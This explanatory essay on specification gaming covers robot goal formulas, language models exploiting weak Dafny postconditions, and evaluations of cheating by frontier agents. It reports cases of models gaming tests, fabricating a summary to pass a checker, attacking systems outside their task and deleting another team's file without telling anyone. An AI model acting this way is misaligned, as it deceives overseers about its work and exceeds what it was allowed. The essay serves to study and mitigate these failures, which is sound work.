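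A designer can make the same mistake in a formula. Let "cleaned" be true whenever the robot finishes cleaning up a mess. The formula □◇cleaned then requires the robot to keep cleaning up messes forever. If nobody else makes any, the robot can satisfy the formula only by making its own.

A better formula describes the state of the room instead of the robot's activity:

□(mess ⇒ ◇¬mess) ∧ □¬spill.

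The first half of the formula requires the room to become clean again after every mess. A robot that tips over the bin and then cleans up would meet this requirement. The second half rules this out, because "spill" is true whenever the robot itself makes a mess. The formula also gives no reward for extra cleaning, so the robot has no reason to leave the bin where the dog will knock it over.

The formula still permits many behaviors that a family would object to. The robot may leave a mess for a year, because "eventually" has no deadline, or remove a coffee stain by throwing away the tablecloth. Locking the children out of the kitchen would even raise the satisfaction probability, since the robot might fail to clean up some of their messes. The designer can add a deadline and a ban on locking doors, but these additions block only the problems that somebody has thought of.

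Hiding a mess can be either specification hacking or exploitation of a labelling error, depending on how the task defines the mess. Dharna and colleagues mention a household robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter, and which might therefore put things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. This is specification hacking, because the clutter really is out of sight. But if "mess" means any dirt at all and the camera can't see under a rug, a robot that sweeps dirt under the rug is exploiting a labelling error.

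Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a robot to clean a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward depended on how many cells a sensor registered as clean. After training, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but had put no dirt in the bin. Osei then trained a second robot with penalties for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt at the end of an episode. It also scored 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four units of dirt to the bin.

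The penalty does not seem to have been enough by itself. The second robot also learned from stored demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, new data overwrote those demonstrations during training, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the first robot. Osei had to know both tricks before writing the penalty, and trained the robots on only one layout.

### Programs that pass the verifier

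The clearest recent test of specification hacking uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a precondition, which the inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which the output must meet. The verifier accepts a program only if it can prove that every allowed input leads to an output that meets the postcondition.

In this setting, program variables have exact values, so no detector can mislabel them, and the proof covers every allowed input instead of a sample. So if an accepted program does the wrong thing, the specification is almost certainly wrong.

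In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny programs. The model earned the full reward when the verifier accepted a program and a smaller one when the program compiled but failed verification. On held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan then read the model's programs for five of these tasks and found that some exploited the specification in one of two ways.

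Some postconditions were too weak to define the task. In an exercise about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, so the model wrote a program that returns 0 for every input. In other tasks, a helper function already contained the answer. An exercise about farmland came with a function that computes the remaining area as ab − a − b + 1. The postcondition required the result to equal that function's value, and the model's program only called the function.

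Only the cowbell program is wrong from a user's point of view. The farmland program returns the value the specification asks for, but it defeats Tan's purpose of teaching the model to work out the algorithm. Tan also noticed the model converging on templates that compile but don't always verify. The reward is faulty in that case because it gives partial credit to programs that don't meet the specification.

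Because Tan examined only five tasks, we can't tell how much of the 58.1% came from loopholes. But the training method suggests why they could have a large influence. It generates eight programs for each task and favours those that score above the group's average, so it learns little from a task on which all eight succeed or all eight fail. If each program independently succeeds with probability p and failures earn nothing, the group contains both outcomes with probability

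1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

If a task has a loophole that the model finds 30% of the time, the chance of getting a useful signal from it is 94%. For a sound task that the model solves 1% of the time, the chance is 8%, or about one-twelfth as high.

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task in a larger benchmark of 2,334 Dafny tasks on how well the specification matched the exercise, how much of the solution the specification gave away and how difficult the task was. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the source of the original training tasks. The filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so these numbers don't show how many specifications were faulty.

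On the filtered tasks, the small model's average reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Tan then trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could make up to four attempts per task and received the verifier's error messages between attempts. It ended with 31.1% of held-out tasks verified.

The larger model solved 5.4% of tasks before training and 31.1% after. The thesis summarises the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, which is a worse measure of what training achieved. The 9.7% belongs to a different model with a different number of attempts, and it includes credit for programs that only compiled. The trained model rarely repaired a failed program. In a logged sample of held-out tasks, 87 of its 90 successes came on the first attempt.

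The training program also penalised the model for changing the specification or inserting the statement "assume false", from which the verifier can prove anything. This is tampering rather than specification hacking, because the finished program need not meet the original specification. Software can often catch tampering by looking for forbidden edits, but it can't detect from the text of a postcondition that "at least 0" poorly describes a packing problem.

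### Testing for empty specifications

In some systems, a language model writes both the specification and the program. This makes the problem worse, because the model can write a postcondition that is always true, and any program will then pass verification.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reran an existing system for writing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on a standard set of Python exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a function or condition in a separate specification. The system's prompt probably explains many of the missing postconditions, since its example had none either. A postcondition can also define the task fully without referring to anything else, so the 1.9% doesn't measure how many specifications were meaningful.

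Vempaty and colleagues reject any program whose postconditions don't refer to the separate specification. This check takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it doesn't test what the specification means. If the specification of "maximum" accepts any non-negative number, a program whose postcondition refers to it can pass the check and still return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Every verified program in the team's own system passes the check, but 11.5% of them failed hidden tests on one set of exercises and 14.8% on another.

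A stronger safeguard is to test the specification on wrong answers. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this when training models to write specifications for existing programs. Its software runs the program on some inputs, replaces the outputs with wrong ones and counts how many of these the specification rejects. In one example, a program finds the largest number in a list and returns −1 if the list is empty. The weak specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in a non-empty list. The stronger one also requires the result to be in the list.

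| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The verifier can accept the program with either specification, but the weaker specification scores 0.25 and the stronger one 0.75. On an unfamiliar benchmark, a model trained with this score verified 50% more programs than one trained only to imitate examples, and its completeness score was 26% higher.

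The score measures how closely a specification describes the program, not how well it captures what the user wanted. If the program has a bug, a specification that includes the bug can still get a perfect score. Detecting this mismatch requires examples from another source. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), test cases exposed postconditions that were too weak even though the program had passed verification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task about pairs of numbers with no common factor. A model's specification for it checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

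A designer can test a temporal formula in the same way, by writing down some bad runs before training and checking that the formula rejects them. This would have exposed the fault in □◇cleaned, which accepts a run in which the robot endlessly tips over the bin and cleans up. It would also have shown that the better formula lacks a deadline, since that formula accepts a run in which a mess lies on the floor for a year.

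### Specification gaming in current models

Language model researchers usually use the terms "specification gaming" or "reward hacking". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly under an evaluation function but that developers or users did not intend. This definition is broader than specification hacking because it includes cases where the agent breaks written rules to pass an automatic check.

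Models were tested in eight settings. In one, the agent has to complete several short tasks, including summarizing an article whose file is empty. A script checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then invented a summary. In another, the agent has to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong output.

The leading models in the study, mostly from 2025, all gamed the evaluation at least some of the time in most settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. The later model gamed evaluations more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Greater ability may explain part of this increase, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to exploit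 it.

Cybersecurity tests give agents a strong incentive to cheat, because an agent succeeds by finding a hidden string of characters, no matter how it does so. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. In one test that was impossible because of a configuration mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

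In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 such tasks. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit rules, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and four cheated more with an anti-cheating prompt than without one. These agents broke a rule stated in plain English, so clearer wording would not have been enough to stop them.

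Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Cheating was less common after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, but 34% of agents still cheated.

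Current models differ widely in how often they cheat on more ordinary work. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from the same test that *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
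|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order of the best models is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. The best current agents rarely cheat on these tasks, while the worst cheat in more than half of their runs.

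One of the scenarios comes close to specification hacking in the strict sense. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It freed the space, as the task required, by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

### The argument for formal goals

Supporters of formal specifications hope that they can secure the goals people intend. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the argument needs four premises:

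1. **The designer can write down the intention.** Every run that satisfies the formula is acceptable. If this premise fails, the agent can hack the specification.
2. **The symbols are true of the world.** When the labelling function reports "no mess", there is no mess.
3. **The reward preserves the formula.** A policy with nearly the highest return also has nearly the highest satisfaction probability.
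4. **The learner finds such a policy.** It also has to do so with an affordable amount of experience.

If all four hold, the agent satisfies the formula about as often as any agent could, and every time it does, the result is acceptable. Even then, the best possible satisfaction probability may be low, and all failures count the same under the formula. If the goal in ¬b U g is out of reach, an arm that stops safely and an arm that smashes the table both have a satisfaction probability of 0.

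The argument is useful even if its premises don't hold perfectly. The probability of an unacceptable run is at most the sum of three probabilities: that the labels show a violation, that they wrongly show success, and that the formula is true of an unacceptable run. If these are 2%, 3% and 5%, at most 10% of runs are unacceptable. A designer can estimate the first from the agent's records and the second by checking a sample of labels. The third depends on things the formula leaves out, so the designer can't estimate it from the formula or the labels. It can also rise during training, as it did when Tan's model learned to return 0.

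The best-known proposal of this kind, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), avoids the third and fourth premises. It calls for a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The verifier checks the finished system and rejects it if training went badly, so the proof doesn't depend on what reward the system was trained on or whether training converged.

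The proposal also makes the first premise less demanding, since a safety specification can list what the system must never do without describing the whole task. "Never enter a room where a child is asleep" is much easier to write than "keep the house nice". But the second premise becomes more demanding, because the proof depends on an accurate model of the world.

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach. The most mature related work is software verification, where the rules of the programming language supply most of the world model. According to Tan, verification already protects some operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorisation systems. One example is Cedar, Amazon's language for deciding who may access what. Even there, engineers rely on testing to check that the running code matches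 the formal model. A household robot would need a model that covers children, dogs and tablecloths, which is far harder to write than the rules of a programming language.

Language models can now write many of the proofs that used to take experts months or years, so supporters have good reason to expect verification to take less work. The difficulty then shifts to writing the specification, which can be slow even for experts. Tan mentions a project in which a team of mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem into a proof language.

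### The case for learning the goal from people

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose learning the goal instead. People give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on the model's rewards. The main assumption is that people can often judge an outcome more easily than they can produce it or describe it in advance. Leike also co-wrote the paper on AGILE, which learned to recognise goal states from examples.

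Feedback is appealing because the designer only has to notice problems, rather than anticipate each one in a formula. A person who watches the cleaning robot tip over the bin will object at once, even without having thought of the symbol "spill" beforehand. They will also object to the locked kitchen door and the missing tablecloth.

Defenders of formal specifications reply that noticing the first mistake is too late if it can't be undone, and that people can't give feedback on events too rare to appear in training. Learned rewards also have loopholes; for example, robots trained on vision-language models have opened the wrong drawer. Adding a clause to a formula permanently closes a known loophole, and a program can check that the new formula is strictly stronger than the old one. Retraining a reward model, by contrast, may fix one error and introduce another.

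Leike and colleagues list this kind of exploitation among the main challenges, and suggest that people keep giving feedback while the agent trains, to correct the reward model's mistakes. In this respect, the permanence of a formula looks like a weakness. The postcondition "at least 0" was as wrong after 500 training steps as at the start, because training could not improve it.

Low cheating rates also offer some support for the learned approach. The best models in Gray Swan's test cheat in about 1% of runs, even though nobody has a formula that covers every way of cheating on ordinary tasks. But the result doesn't show which part of their training made the difference, and a 1% failure rate is too high for an action that can do irreversible harm.

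People may be unable to judge the outcome of a large or technical task. Nobody can confirm that a long program is correct for every input by reading it, but a verifier can prove that it meets a postcondition. Leike and colleagues propose training other AI systems to help people evaluate the work, starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones. But these assistants need goals too, and their errors can pass into the next reward model. By contrast, a small, well-tested program can check a proof even if the system that wrote it is unreliable.

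A designer can also combine the two methods, using formulas for the few things an agent must never do and a learned reward for everything else. The agent might also treat the formula as evidence of what the designer meant, as in inverse reward design. Combining the methods reduces what each has to cover, but a strong learner will still look for behaviour that the formulas allow and the reward model overrates.

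Either method would have had difficulty preventing the file deletion in Gray Swan's test. Deleting the file satisfies a formula that requires free space, and a reviewer who checks only the amount of free space would approve the result. Preventing the deletion would take either a rule against deleting files that other teams are using and a reliable way to detect such use, or a reviewer who knows to ask the other team.
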